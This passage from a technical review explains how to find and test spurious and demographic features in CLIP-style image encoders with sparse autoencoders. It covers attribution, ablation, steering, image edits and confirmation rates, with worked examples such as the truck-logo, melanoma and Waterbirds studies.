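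Whether a background is spurious depends on the task and on how the data were collected. A latent for white studio backdrops is useful for separating catalogue pictures from snapshots, but it would be spurious in a classifier for types of shoe if the boot pictures came from a catalogue and the sandal pictures from holiday photographs.

### Gender, age and race

Researchers usually find demographic latents by comparing activations between labeled groups of people. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, trained Matryoshka autoencoders on the last layer of CLIP's image encoder. They trained their main dictionary on FairFace, a collection of cropped face photographs labeled by gender, age and race. They used these labels to select the latents but not to train the dictionary.

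For each group, they kept latents that were active on at least 90% of its images but on less than 90% of every other group's images. They then chose the one with the highest average activation. This rule doesn't require a large difference between groups, so a latent active on 91% of images of women and 89% of images of men would qualify as a "female" latent.

To suppress the chosen latents, they set the activations to zero and mixed the resulting reconstruction with the original embedding, usually in proportions of 60% to 40%. They measured the effect with Max Skew. For each prompt, such as one describing an occupation, the encoder retrieves the 1,000 best-matching faces. If a share r(g) of them belongs to group g and there are G groups, then

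Max Skew = max over g of log( r(g) / (1/G) ).

The paper multiplies this by 100. The intervention on ViT-B/16's image encoder lowered the average score for prompts with adjectives from 21.9 to 14.2. For two genders, a score of 21.9 means that about 62% of the retrieved faces belong to one gender, and 14.2 means about 58%. The score for occupations also fell, from 33.5 to 21.5, but the score for activities hardly changed (19.8 to 20.0).

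The comparison with random latents changes how we should read these results.

| Bias measured | Random latents switched off | Matching latents switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Age | 95.8 | 83.2 |
| Race | 61.0 | 55.8 |

Switching off the gender latents reduced gender skew barely more than switching off random ones, so most of the reduction must have come from passing the embedding through an autoencoder trained on faces. The age and race results are better evidence that the selected latents matter. When the reconstruction fully replaced the embedding, switching off the age latents lowered gender skew further (to 9.2) than switching off the gender latents did (to 10.5). An and colleagues found that 40% of the 25 age latents were skewed by gender.

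A lower skew can also mean that the embedding has lost information. An encoder that retrieved faces at random from a balanced collection would have almost no skew but would be useless for search. On ten easy ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.5% with the 60% mixture and to 59.1% when the reconstruction replaced the embedding completely.

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, give a clearer example of a side effect. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the image embeddings of CLIP's ViT-B/16, then selected the 16 latents whose pre-activation values differed most between men and women in CelebA. Subtracting these latents from the embedding reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the gender distributions of the retrieved images and the dataset from 0.114 to 0.061. But the worst-group AUROC for hair colour fell from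 0.755 to 0.528, close to guessing.

Bărbălau and colleagues explain that the latents represented people together with their gender, so removing them also removed information about hair. Suppose the latent for women has direction (0.8, 0.6) and the latent for men has direction (0.8, −0.6), where the first number represents features that people share, such as hair, and the second represents gender. Removing both directions removes both kinds of information. Subtracting the second direction from the first gives (0, 1.2), and removing only this direction removes gender but keeps hair.

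Their method finds a similar difference by training a linear classifier for gender on the 16 latents and combining the latents' encoder directions with the classifier's weights. Removing the resulting direction preserved hair colour, keeping the AUROC at 0.752, but reduced gender skew less, lowering the divergence only to 0.079.

Gender information also appears in attention heads. Besides the head-level study by Yasser and colleagues, Yeo and colleagues ran tests with generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. In the ten occupations with the largest gender gaps, ViT-B/16's accuracy differed by an average of 74.0 points between men and women. Mean-ablating the suspected heads reduced the gap to 43.9 points, and the full method reduced it to 10.0. But applying the full method to random heads reduced it to 30.5, so much of the improvement did not depend on finding the right heads.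 The heads for gender were also the heads behind the mistakes, which was not true of the background heads in Waterbirds.

### What a latent called "woman" may contain

Training does little to make an autoencoder separate features that almost always occur together. If most women in the training photographs appear with long hair, make-up and soft lighting, the autoencoder can reconstruct those images with fewer active latents by using one for the whole combination. An automatic label for that latent is likely to name only the most familiar part, "woman". In the study by An and colleagues, a "female" latent from a dictionary trained on CelebA also responded to a hairstyle. Latents from a dictionary trained on FairFace corresponded more closely to demographic groups, perhaps because FairFace's tightly cropped faces show less clothing and background.

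An auditor can check what such a latent represents by comparing its activations on women with short hair and men with long hair, and on the same person in different clothes. Portraits and snapshots of the same people help separate gender from photographic style. If the latent responds to hairstyle, removing it may make a hair-colour classifier less accurate while leaving much of the gender information in place.

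Even if a latent does respond to women, that is not evidence of unfair treatment, because a search for "a woman riding a bicycle" needs that information. A search for "doctor" would be unfair if it missed women who are doctors more often than men who are doctors. Whether this happens can differ between systems built on similar encoders. DIAL improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA by removing gender-related latents, but Yeo and colleagues left that dataset out because they found no significant gender bias there in zero-shot CLIP. A system can also treat women worse even if nobody finds a "woman" latent, because latents for hair and clothing can carry the same information.

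The table lists the evidence that usually supports each kind of feature, and the confusions to rule out before testing it further.

| Feature | Where it appears | Typical evidence | Usual confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | late attention heads and their latents | better object classification after suppressing the heads | image borders; letter shapes mistaken for word meaning |
| Watermarks and logos | last-layer latents; some text latents in late heads | a few top images; for logos, adding one to test images | any printed text; caption bars; the object that usually carries the mark |
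| Backgrounds | late heads; local and whole-image latents | group accuracy after suppressing heads or latents | the animal in front; scene recognition mistaken for reliance |
| Demographic attributes | last-layer latents; late heads | different activations between labeled groups; less skewed retrieval after removal | hair, clothing, age or photographic style; lost information mistaken for fairness |

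## Testing whether a prediction depends on a feature

The table lists five ways an auditor can test whether a prediction depends on a selected candidate, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Test | What changes | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Lens | nothing | the latent's direction resembles the class prompt |
| Gradient attribution | nothing | a slightly higher activation would raise the score |
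| Ablation | one activation, set to zero | this prediction uses the latent |
| Steering | one activation, added or amplified | the output responds to the direction, even on images that lack the feature |
| Image editing | the pixels | the whole system responds to the feature |

Logit Lens and gradient attribution only estimate the effect of changing an activation, while ablation and steering change it and rerun the rest of the network. Image editing does not rely on the dictionary, but it cannot alone show which component responded.

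### Logit Lens and gradient attribution

Logit Lens passes a latent's direction through CLIP's final normalisation and projection as if no other latent were active. It then compares the result, vⱼ, with the prompt's embedding t:

Lⱼ = cos(vⱼ, t).

The name comes from language models, where logits are the scores used to compute word probabilities. Lⱼ is the same for every image, so a lettering latent may have a high score for "garbage truck" and still contribute nothing to the prediction when the truck in the picture has no lettering.

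Dreyer and colleagues therefore estimate a separate attribution for each image. Let y be the cosine similarity between image and prompt, and aⱼ the latent's activation. The quantity of interest is how far y falls when aⱼ becomes zero. They approximate it by activation times gradient,

Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ.

The gradient is the slope of y at the current activation, so the estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation falls to zero. The estimate is fast to compute because one backward pass gives the slope for every latent.

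If the offset in the final normalisation is small, the formula becomes

Rⱼ ≈ sⱼ (Lⱼ − y cⱼ),

where cⱼ is the cosine between vⱼ and the image embedding, and sⱼ is a positive factor that grows with the activation. The attribution is therefore the Logit Lens score minus a correction, scaled by the latent's strength. The correction is large when the image already matches the prompt well and the latent already makes up much of the embedding.

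### Deletion and insertion on ImageNet

Dreyer and colleagues compared such scores with real ablations, using CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 50 test images from each of 100 ImageNet classes, with the class name as the prompt. In the deletion test, they set the ten highest-ranked latents to zero one after another and recorded the image's similarity to the prompt at each step. In the insertion test, they started with every latent at zero and restored them in order of rank. A good ranking makes the similarity fall quickly in the deletion test and recover quickly in the insertion test. They ran the deletion test once with each image's own scores and once with scores averaged over the class.

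The area under the curve summarises each test, and lower is better for deletion. Deleting active latents in random order scored about 25 to 26, and Logit Lens alone scored about 20. Three methods that also use the activation did clearly better, scoring around 17: activation times gradient, activation times Logit Lens, and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over ten steps.

The paper's main text reports that activation times gradient did best throughout, but activation times Logit Lens seems to have been slightly ahead in one deletion test, at 16.60 against 16.76. The supplement describes the two as comparable for deletion. The correction term probably matters more for insertion, where activation times Logit Lens often did worse. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that interactions between latents have more influence when only a few latents are active.

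Averaged attributions also depend on which images are averaged. When the researchers used 500 random images instead of images from the class, every method that needs reference images did much worse, and plain Logit Lens did best. Attributions for a class such as "garbage truck" should therefore be averaged over images of that class.

These tests show that highly ranked latents are influential on average. An auditor assessing a candidate needs to know whether the estimate for that particular latent is right, which these tests don't establish.

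### When the gradient has the wrong sign

Suppose a dictionary has two perpendicular directions of length 1, truck = (1, 0) and logo = (0, 1). An image activates them at 3 and 4, so its embedding is (3, 4), with length 5. The prompt "truck" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), so CLIP has learned to associate the logo with trucks. The similarity is

(3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.96.

Ablating the logo leaves (3, 0), which has a similarity of 0.80. The logo's true effect is therefore +0.16. The slope at the current activation is

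∂y/∂a = 0.6/5 − 0.96 × 4/25 = −0.0336,

and multiplying by 4 gives an attribution of about −0.13. The estimate says that the logo lowers the similarity, when in fact it raises it.

Normalisation causes this, because cosine similarity depends only on the embedding's direction. A stronger logo therefore raises the similarity only until the mixture of truck and logo matches the prompt. As the logo's activation rises from 0, the similarity climbs from 0.80 to a peak of 1.00 at an activation of 2.25, then falls to 0.96 at 4. The gradient measures the slope beyond the peak, where a stronger logo lowers the similarity, while ablation compares the image with one that has no logo.

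| Measure | Truck | Logo |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Activation times Logit Lens | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Fall in similarity after ablation | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Activation times Logit Lens gets the signs right here but wrongly ranks the two latents as equal. Averaging the slope over the path from 0 to 4, with the truck's activation held fixed, would give the correct +0.16.

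The two gradient attributions cancel because multiplying the whole activation vector by a positive constant does not change the cosine. The attributions of all latents, the decoder's offset and the reconstruction error must therefore sum to zero. If some are positive, others must be negative, even if every latent helps.

The reversal can also occur at the lower similarities typical of CLIP. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 to the prompt, and one of its latents has a cosine of 0.5 with the image embedding and a Logit Lens score of 0.1. If that latent is perpendicular to the others, ablating it lowers the similarity by 0.011 after rescaling, but the gradient estimate for an embedding of length 1 is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = −0.025. A selection rule that requires high relevance would drop this latent before anyone tested it.

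There is little reason to rely on approximate attribution when testing a candidate in the last layer. Dreyer and colleagues' dictionaries have 64 active latents per image, and ablating each of them means repeating only the final normalisation and projection, which takes far less computation than one run of the encoder. In a middle layer, each ablation requires rerunning all later layers, so attribution is useful for making a shortlist.

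The test also has to measure the right output. Suppose the classifier in the example also has a prompt "billboard" with the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The image's similarity to it is 1.00, so the classifier predicts "billboard" instead of "truck". Without the logo, the similarity is 0.60 for "billboard" and 0.80 for "truck", so the classifier correctly predicts "truck". Ablating the logo corrects the classification even though it lowers the score for "truck". For zero-shot classification, the difference between the top two classes' similarities is therefore more informative than the similarity to one prompt.

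### Ablating and steering a latent

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes an intervention that leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

1. Encode the activation x and compute the reconstruction x̂.
2. Store the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change the latent's activation.
4. Decode the result and add e back.
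5. Run the rest of the system and compare its output with the original output.

Setting aⱼ to zero gives x − aⱼwⱼ, where wⱼ is the latent's direction. In one example, CLIP's ViT-B/16 with a trained linear classifier recognised a blue jay. When the researchers suppressed a latent for blue feathers, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another, they suppressed a sand latent in every patch of a beach picture in DINOv2. The segmentation of the sand changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while other regions hardly changed.

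The results are specific and make sense, which is better evidence that a prediction depends on a feature than a general loss of accuracy would be. But they are selected examples, reported without success rates, and Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that finding latents suitable for manipulation still takes manual exploration.

Ablation can only test a latent on images where it is active. Steering adds the latent's direction wⱼ to the representation x of an image without the feature, giving x + swⱼ, where s is the strength. This is useful for rare artifacts, since an auditor with twelve watermarked images can still steer thousands of unmarked ones. But if the direction represents both watermarks and trucks, steering will raise the score for "truck" even if adding a real watermark would not.

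The result also depends on the layer. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) introduced measures of how precisely steering a latent affects CLIP's output. When they suppressed latents for spurious features, they got the best results in the middle layers. A candidate that has little effect in the last layer may therefore be worth testing again with a dictionary from an earlier layer.

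The steering strength s should be based on real images, for example the latent's median activation on images that contain the mark. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) found in experiments on language models that the way strength was set affected how interventions compared. Steering two candidates at s = 10 may not be a fair comparison if one normally reaches an activation of 12 and the other only 2.

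### The melanoma study

Dreyer and colleagues analyzed the latents behind a skin-lesion classifier's predictions, edited images, and then repaired the classifier. They had trained the classifier, a logistic regression, to separate melanoma from other lesions using embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP-style model for skin images. The training data came from ISIC and included 3,629 melanoma images and 4,000 others. Attribution showed that latents for red and pink hues were among the most relevant to the non-melanoma class, so the classifier was apparently using redness as evidence against melanoma.

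The researchers tested the resulting prediction by doubling the red channel of each test image, capping values at the channel's maximum.

| Test images | Melanoma accuracy | Non-melanoma accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5% | 68.1% |
| With more red | 59.9% | 82.8% |

Both changes are in the predicted direction. The share of melanomas that the classifier missed rose from 19.5% to 40.1%. The average of the two accuracies understates this problem because it fell by only about three points, from 74.3% to 71.4%.

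They then used one of the red latents to repair the classifier. They took non-melanoma images on which the latent was strongly active and others on which it was weak, and subtracted the mean embedding of the weak group from that of the strong group. This gave a direction u for redness. They trained a new classifier on embeddings shifted by random amounts along this direction,

x′ = x + 0.5(p − 0.5)u, with p drawn evenly between 0 and 1,

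so redness became a less reliable cue. When they added red to the test images, the new classifier's melanoma accuracy fell by 5.1 points instead of 20.6, with standard errors of about two points. Larger shifts during training made the classifier less sensitive still.

The image edit is strong evidence that the original classifier depended on colour, because it changed the input to the whole system and had a large effect in the expected direction. The repair links that effect to the latent, because a shift along a direction derived from the latent's activations removed most of it. The repair would be stronger evidence if the study had compared it with equally large shifts in random directions.

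The study is less clear about whether the redness is spurious. Dreyer and colleagues describe it as a background artifact, but the edit reddened the lesion as well as the skin around it. After the repair, the latent still counted slightly in favour of melanoma. They consider this valid if the latent responds to the lesion itself, since some melanomas are red. Reddening only the skin outside the lesion would separate the effect of background redness from that of redness in the lesion. Doubling the green channel would show how much of the effect came from distorting the colours in general.

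### Random latents and compensation

Ablating almost any active latent changes the output a little, so a candidate latent's effect needs to be compared with the effect of ablating other latents that are active on the test images. In a dictionary where 64 of 30,000 latents are active on each image, a randomly chosen latent has a 0.2% chance on average of being active on a given image. Ablating it would usually change nothing, so even a candidate with little effect would seem important by comparison.

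*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives a good example of this control. The experiment ablated 26 latents associated with self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B and, for comparison, three random sets of 26 latents matched to them on how often they were active and on their average activation. Self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8% after the targeted ablation but rose slightly, to 4.2%, after the random ones.

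For an image encoder, the matched random sets should also be tested on the same images as the candidate and contain the same number of latents. With 20 such sets, a candidate no different from a random set would have the largest effect about once in 21 tries. The test images should be new, because a latent selected for its large effect on some images will tend to look influential on those images.

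A small effect can also be misleading, because the feature may be split across several latents. It therefore helps to ablate latents together if they have similar labels or are often active on the same images, and to record the change in score as well as flipped predictions.

Later layers may also compensate for an ablation. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the weak effect of ablating CLIP neurons to this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how neurons in the last layer changed after an attention head was removed. The neurons that compensated most usually did so by suppressing the relevant output less than before. Removing only a component's direct contribution, as Gandelsman and colleagues did with location heads on Waterbirds, avoids this compensation but also leaves out how later layers would have used the information.

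### Reconstruction error and unnatural activations

An auditor who ablates a latent without adding back the reconstruction error removes both the latent and the error from the embedding. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy on the original embeddings, 76% on their reconstructions and 75% on reconstructions without the candidate latent. Only one of the five lost points comes from removing the latent, and the rest come from the autoencoder. Adding the error back, as Stevens and colleagues do, avoids this problem. If a method must use reconstructions, the right baseline is the unedited reconstruction. *Beyond Interpretability*, a 2025 study that amplifies latents in CLIP, includes a reconstruction-only variant of this kind.

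The error term can also contain part of the feature. If the dictionary represents only half of a logo's effect and the rest is in e, ablation with the error added back removes only the half in the dictionary, while editing the image changes both halves.

Interventions can create activations that no image would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the natural activations for a class lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the origin. In their experiments, three common kinds of intervention, including sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, moved activations away from the natural distribution.

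Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the output of later layers. For example, if the next operation is a matrix W and the shift v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh for any activation h. The shift is harmful when the unusual activation triggers a part of the network that real images would not, because the output may then change as predicted but for the wrong reason. Only normalisation and projection follow CLIP's last layer, so this is less likely there than in the middle of the network.

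Setting a sparse latent to zero is usually safer than steering it, because the latent is already zero on most images. It is also better than setting the latent to its average, which is called mean ablation. A latent with an activation of 5 on 1% of images and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.05, a value it doesn't have on any image. Attention heads and ordinary neurons have no natural zero, so mean ablation suits them better. When steering, the auditor can compare the length and nearest-neighbour distance of the edited activations with those of activations from real images.

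### Repeating the ablation with another dictionary

An ablation effect may also depend on how one training run happened to divide up the activations. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders with different random seeds in each of three settings, two with DINOv2 and one with SigLIP. Li paired each sampled latent with its match in another autoencoder, based on the similarity of their directions, and ablated each one separately. If δ and δ′ are the resulting changes in the encoder's output, the error is

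ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over the test images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, which means that the difference was no more than half the size of the first change.

In SigLIP, 1,057 of 2,560 pairs passed (41%). In the two DINOv2 settings, 12% and 70% passed. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes are not accidental. Replacing the single match with a fitted combination of all of the other autoencoder's latents raised the SigLIP count only to 1,104, so features split across several latents explain few of the failures.

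These dictionaries were trained on only 4,000 images, and the SigLIP ones had about 223 active latents per patch, so the percentages may differ for the sparser dictionaries that auditors often use. The result still supports repeating an important ablation with a second seed. If the effect does not repeat, the first ablation still changed the output, but the failure suggests that the latent is not a stable unit of the encoder, so a claim about "the watermark feature" would be too strong.

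### Edits that change only the feature

Editing the image avoids the problems of the dictionary, but an edit can change more than the feature being tested. Erasing a watermark may blur the truck behind it, and a model that fills in the gap may change the lighting. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi group image patches by their CLIP embeddings, mask one group at a time and measure how the prediction changes. This makes it easy to test a whole background, but a masked image doesn't look like an ordinary photograph, so the mask itself may cause some of the change.

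A sham edit, such as painting over an equal area elsewhere in the image, measures this side effect. Subtracting its effect from that of the real edit gives the effect of the feature. The dictionary can also show whether the real edit changed too much, for example if erasing the watermark also switches off latents for wheels and doors.

The location of the edit also matters, because Han and colleagues found that a latent's most active patch may not contain what activates it. Their "roaring face" latent activated only when eyes and a nose were present along with an open mouth, so erasing the eyes could switch it off and make it look like an eye latent.

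An auditor can combine an edit with an ablation to test whether a component is responsible for a feature's effect. The auditor runs the classifier on images with and without the feature, with the component both on and off. In the truck experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues, removing ten text-sensitive feature maps cancelled the logo's effect, so those maps seem to account for the whole drop in accuracy. If adding the logo had still lowered accuracy by two points without them, other components would have been responsible for part of the effect.

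The same images should appear in every condition, so that the auditor can count individual changes. If b predictions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, chance alone would make b and c about equal. A rough test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and values above about 2 are unlikely to come from chance. A net loss of 18 correct predictions gives z = 4.2 if all the changes are losses, but only 1.8 if there are 60 losses and 42 gains.

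## How often discovered features affect downstream results

Ablations and image edits can confirm that a prediction depends on a particular feature. To judge a whole search, an auditor also needs to know what share of the discovered features affect predictions. That share depends on which latents the auditor includes in the total and on what kind of system uses the encoder.

### Four denominators

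Suppose an auditor selects 200 candidates from a dictionary of 30,000 latents, and ablation shows that 40 of them change a truck classifier's predictions. In this invented example, the auditor could calculate four different rates from the same 40 latents.

| Denominator | Latents | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 30,000 | 0.13% |
| Active latents | 17,000 | 0.24% |
| Latents with a usable label | 8,000 | 0.5% |
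| Selected candidates | 200 | 20% |

The 20% measures how well the selection works. The other three rates are lower bounds on the share of latents that matter, because the auditor never tested the latents outside the selection. Testing a random sample of the active, unselected latents would help estimate how many influential ones the selection missed. If 2 of 200 changed predictions, the estimate would be roughly 170.

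*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that causal interventions do not solve the multiple-testing problem when researchers evaluate thousands of latents. Even with 20 matched random sets as a control, about one in 21 candidates with no special effect would pass, so about eight of the 40 confirmations would be due to chance.

We found no study that reports what share of candidate spurious features in a CLIP encoder were confirmed by intervention. The truck-logo experiment and the melanoma study each tested one feature, and DIAL's accuracy gains came from removing selected latents together. The closest evidence is about how many latents, spurious or not, can change an output at all.

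### A clear label is a weak guide to influence

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored all 65,536 latents of a dictionary trained on layer 22 of CLIP's ViT-L/14 for interpretability and steerability. A latent's interpretability score is the CLIP-Dissect score of its best label among 1,197 concepts. To measure steerability, they gave a white image to LLaVA, a multimodal language model that uses this encoder, and set one latent to a fixed value at every position. They then asked for a one-word description and measured how similar the answer was to the latent's label.

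| | Above-average steerability | Below-average steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average interpretability | 12,348 (18.8%) | 13,022 (19.9%) |
| Below-average interpretability | 16,403 (25.0%) | 23,763 (36.3%) |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that only about 19% of latents are both interpretable and steerable. But they count a latent as interpretable or steerable if it scores above average on that measure, so the 19% is not an absolute rate. If the two scores were unrelated, about 17% of latents would be above average on both.

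Latents with above-average interpretability were only slightly more likely than the rest to have above-average steerability (49% versus 41%). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a similarly weak association across 90 dictionaries for language models, with a rank correlation of about 0.30.

The steerability score also depends on the label. If a watermark latent is labeled "truck" and steering it makes LLaVA output "logo", the latent gets a low score despite its strong effect. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the latents that are below average on both scores as largely inactive, so dividing by only the active latents would give a higher share.

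### Measuring steerability with CLIP's own vocabulary

Joseph and colleagues measured steerability without labels. They used CLIP's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers numbered 0 to 11, and dictionaries with 49,152 latents.

1. Embed 5,000 words with CLIP's text encoder, and convert each image's similarities to them into probabilities P(v) over the words v.
2. Set one latent's activation to a fixed strength at every patch, run the rest of the encoder, and compute the new probabilities P′(v).
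3. Average the squared changes over the images.

Written out over the vocabulary, the score is

S = average over images of Σᵥ (P′(v) − P(v))².

When the original probabilities are spread thinly over many words, S is close to 1 if steering moves all of the probability to one word, and about 1/n if steering spreads it evenly over n words. Joseph and colleagues count a latent as steerable if S is above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words.

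In the deeper layers, 10–15% of latents were steerable. In layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled latents (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of these moved all the probability to a single word. The share was similar for neurons, but each layer has only 768 of them, so the main advantage of latents is their number. Using a quarter of the neurons in layer 11, the researchers could steer towards about 50 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 550 using a quarter of the latents.

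The 11% figure is the clearest available for how many CLIP latents can influence the output when steered, but it does not mean that 11% of latents affect ordinary predictions. Joseph and colleagues used a steering strength of 150, above which the output stopped changing, and they acknowledge that steering may push activations outside their normal range. Real photographs may never activate a latent so strongly.

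The score can also be too low for coherent features. Steering one latent promoted "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor", with no single word dominating. A latent for such a background could fall below the threshold even if it affects many predictions. The score can also be too high, since a latent that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score about 0.5 despite mixing unrelated concepts.

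### Suppressing known features and misleading text

Joseph and colleagues also ablated latents linked to known spurious features. On Waterbirds, the spurious feature was the background. On CelebA, they reversed the usual task by classifying gender, with blond hair as the spurious feature. They selected latents whose average activation was at least τ higher on images with the spurious feature than on images without it. They chose τ on validation images, using a strict setting that aimed to improve both overall and worst-group accuracy and a relaxed setting that allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

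The table gives the best worst-group accuracy across layers and dictionaries. The neuron and random results are for the relaxed setting.

| Dataset | No ablation | Latents, strict | Latents, relaxed | Neurons | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% | 80.6% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% | 22.4% | 22.6% |

The strict gains are small. On CelebA, the percentages correspond to an increase from 140 to 146 correct answers out of 180, and the researchers reported the best of many combinations. The relaxed gains are more convincing. They correspond to 16 more correct answers on CelebA and 91 more out of 642 on Waterbirds, while no random set of latents gained more than two on either dataset. However, the random sets were a weak control, because only 300 to 700 of the latents are active on a typical patch and the paper does not describe choosing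 random latents that were as active as the selected ones.

The best layers differed between the datasets, with layer 5 best for backgrounds and layer 9 best for blond hair in the relaxed setting. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to separate early, before later layers mix them with other information. Trying only the last layer, layer 11, would have missed most of the effect on Waterbirds, where its best relaxed result was 23.8%.

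To find latents that respond to misleading written text, the researchers compared activations on ordinary ImageNet pictures with activations on copies that had a wrong word added. They selected last-layer latents that were more active on the copies, then added any latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. This gave 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary. The table compares suppressing these latents with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that inserts a learned token before the class name in the prompt.

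| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Latents suppressed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Suppressing the 495 latents improved accuracy on all three collections of misleading pictures and reduced ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 points. This is good evidence that the latents together carry information about written text that affects zero-shot classification. Because the researchers suppressed them all at once, the result does not show how many matter individually, and a few could account for most of the gain.

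The researchers already knew which features to look for, and they chose the latents by comparing images with and without those features, so none of these experiments measures how often a label-free search succeeds.

### What activates a latent and what it changes

A latent can be active whenever a feature is present and still have a different effect from the one its top images suggest. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied this gap in DINOv3, which learned from images alone, and in SigLIP 2. They changed one patch latent and used a separate decoder to turn the edited activations back into a picture. For a patch activation h, the edit is

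h′ = h + (γ − 1)aw,

where a is the latent's activation and w its direction. Setting γ to 0 removes the latent's contribution, and values above 1 amplify it. One latent's top images suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fitted a particular pose or a bird in flight. Amplifying the latent turned the tail whiter, which supports the first interpretation.

Gu and colleagues tested such explanations by asking a language model which of two similar images activated a latent more. For SigLIP 2 on a collection of bird photographs, the language model was right 61.0% of the time after seeing only the latent's top images, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images with low activation raised this to 67.9%, and adding the edited pictures raised it to 69.2%. Across four datasets and both encoders, the edited pictures improved accuracy in seven of eight cases, but never by more than 1.8 points. Images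 with low activation helped more and don't require a decoder, so an auditor should use them first.

The edits changed the latent in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases for patch latents and 87.0% for class-token latents. The researchers used a different procedure for class-token latents, steering a combination of patch latents that they had identified as influential using gradients. Some of the failures may come from the image decoder.

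The class-token results also suggest that single ablations can understate influence. Steering only a few patch latents produced slight changes, and the effect levelled off at around 128 latents. The study did not measure predictions, so its percentages do not measure the share of latents that affect a classifier.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, shows an extreme form of the gap in a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal matched each of the 22 to the latent with the most similar direction, ignoring the sign, then tested the match by ablation and steering. In a deliberately poor dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with two of 22 in a well-trained dictionary.

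Opposite directions explain some of these cases. Suppose the model represents snow along d and sand along −d. If the comparison ignores the sign, a latent with direction d matches both, but it is active only for snow, so ablating it on pictures of sand changes nothing. Subtracting d from an activation would still steer the output towards sand, so an ablation with no effect does not prove that a direction has no influence. These rates come from a toy model with synthetic data and should not be used as estimates for CLIP.

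### Zero-shot prompts and linear probes

A latent can affect one classifier but not another. As in the water latent example, a two-class zero-shot choice depends on a single direction, the difference between the two prompt embeddings. In 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with that difference, so most latents will have little effect. With 1,000 classes, the differences between prompts can span the whole space, and almost any latent could change the choice between some pair of similar classes. A confirmation rate measured on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a two-class classifier.

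A two-class linear probe also uses a single direction, but it learns that direction from its training images. An auditor should therefore test a candidate feature again on each probe, even if the feature has no effect on zero-shot classification, and repeat the test whenever the probe is retrained on new images.

Stevens and colleagues' blue-feather and sand edits show that individual latents can affect linear classifiers. To find such latents, they selected a relevant part of a picture, such as the blue jay's wing, and inspected the latents most active there. This is a sensible way to investigate one prediction, but it favours latents with an obvious connection to the class, so the successful edits cannot show how often an arbitrary latent would affect a classifier.

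A CLIP dictionary with 24,576 latents contained a "Brazil" latent that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. A classifier for street scenes or sports could use this latent as a shortcut. The images show only what activates the latent, so finding out whether a particular classifier relies on it would require testing that classifier.

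### Steering a language model through its image encoder

A multimodal language model makes the test harder because its output is text and depends on the question. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) steer LLaVA without changing its weights. LLaVA receives patch activations from layer 22 of CLIP's ViT-L/14. They encode each activation with a sparse autoencoder, set the chosen latent to a fixed value α, and leave the other latents unchanged. The decoder then converts the result back into a patch activation, which LLaVA processes as usual. A high α inserts the concept into the answer, and a low α suppresses it.

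This shows an image encoder feature can affect what a language model writes. But the procedure replaces the whole activation with a reconstruction, so a fair baseline is LLaVA's answer with an unedited reconstruction. It also changes the latent on all 576 patches, whereas a real watermark covers only a few. A more realistic estimate would come from setting the latent only where a watermark would appear, to a value measured on real watermarks.

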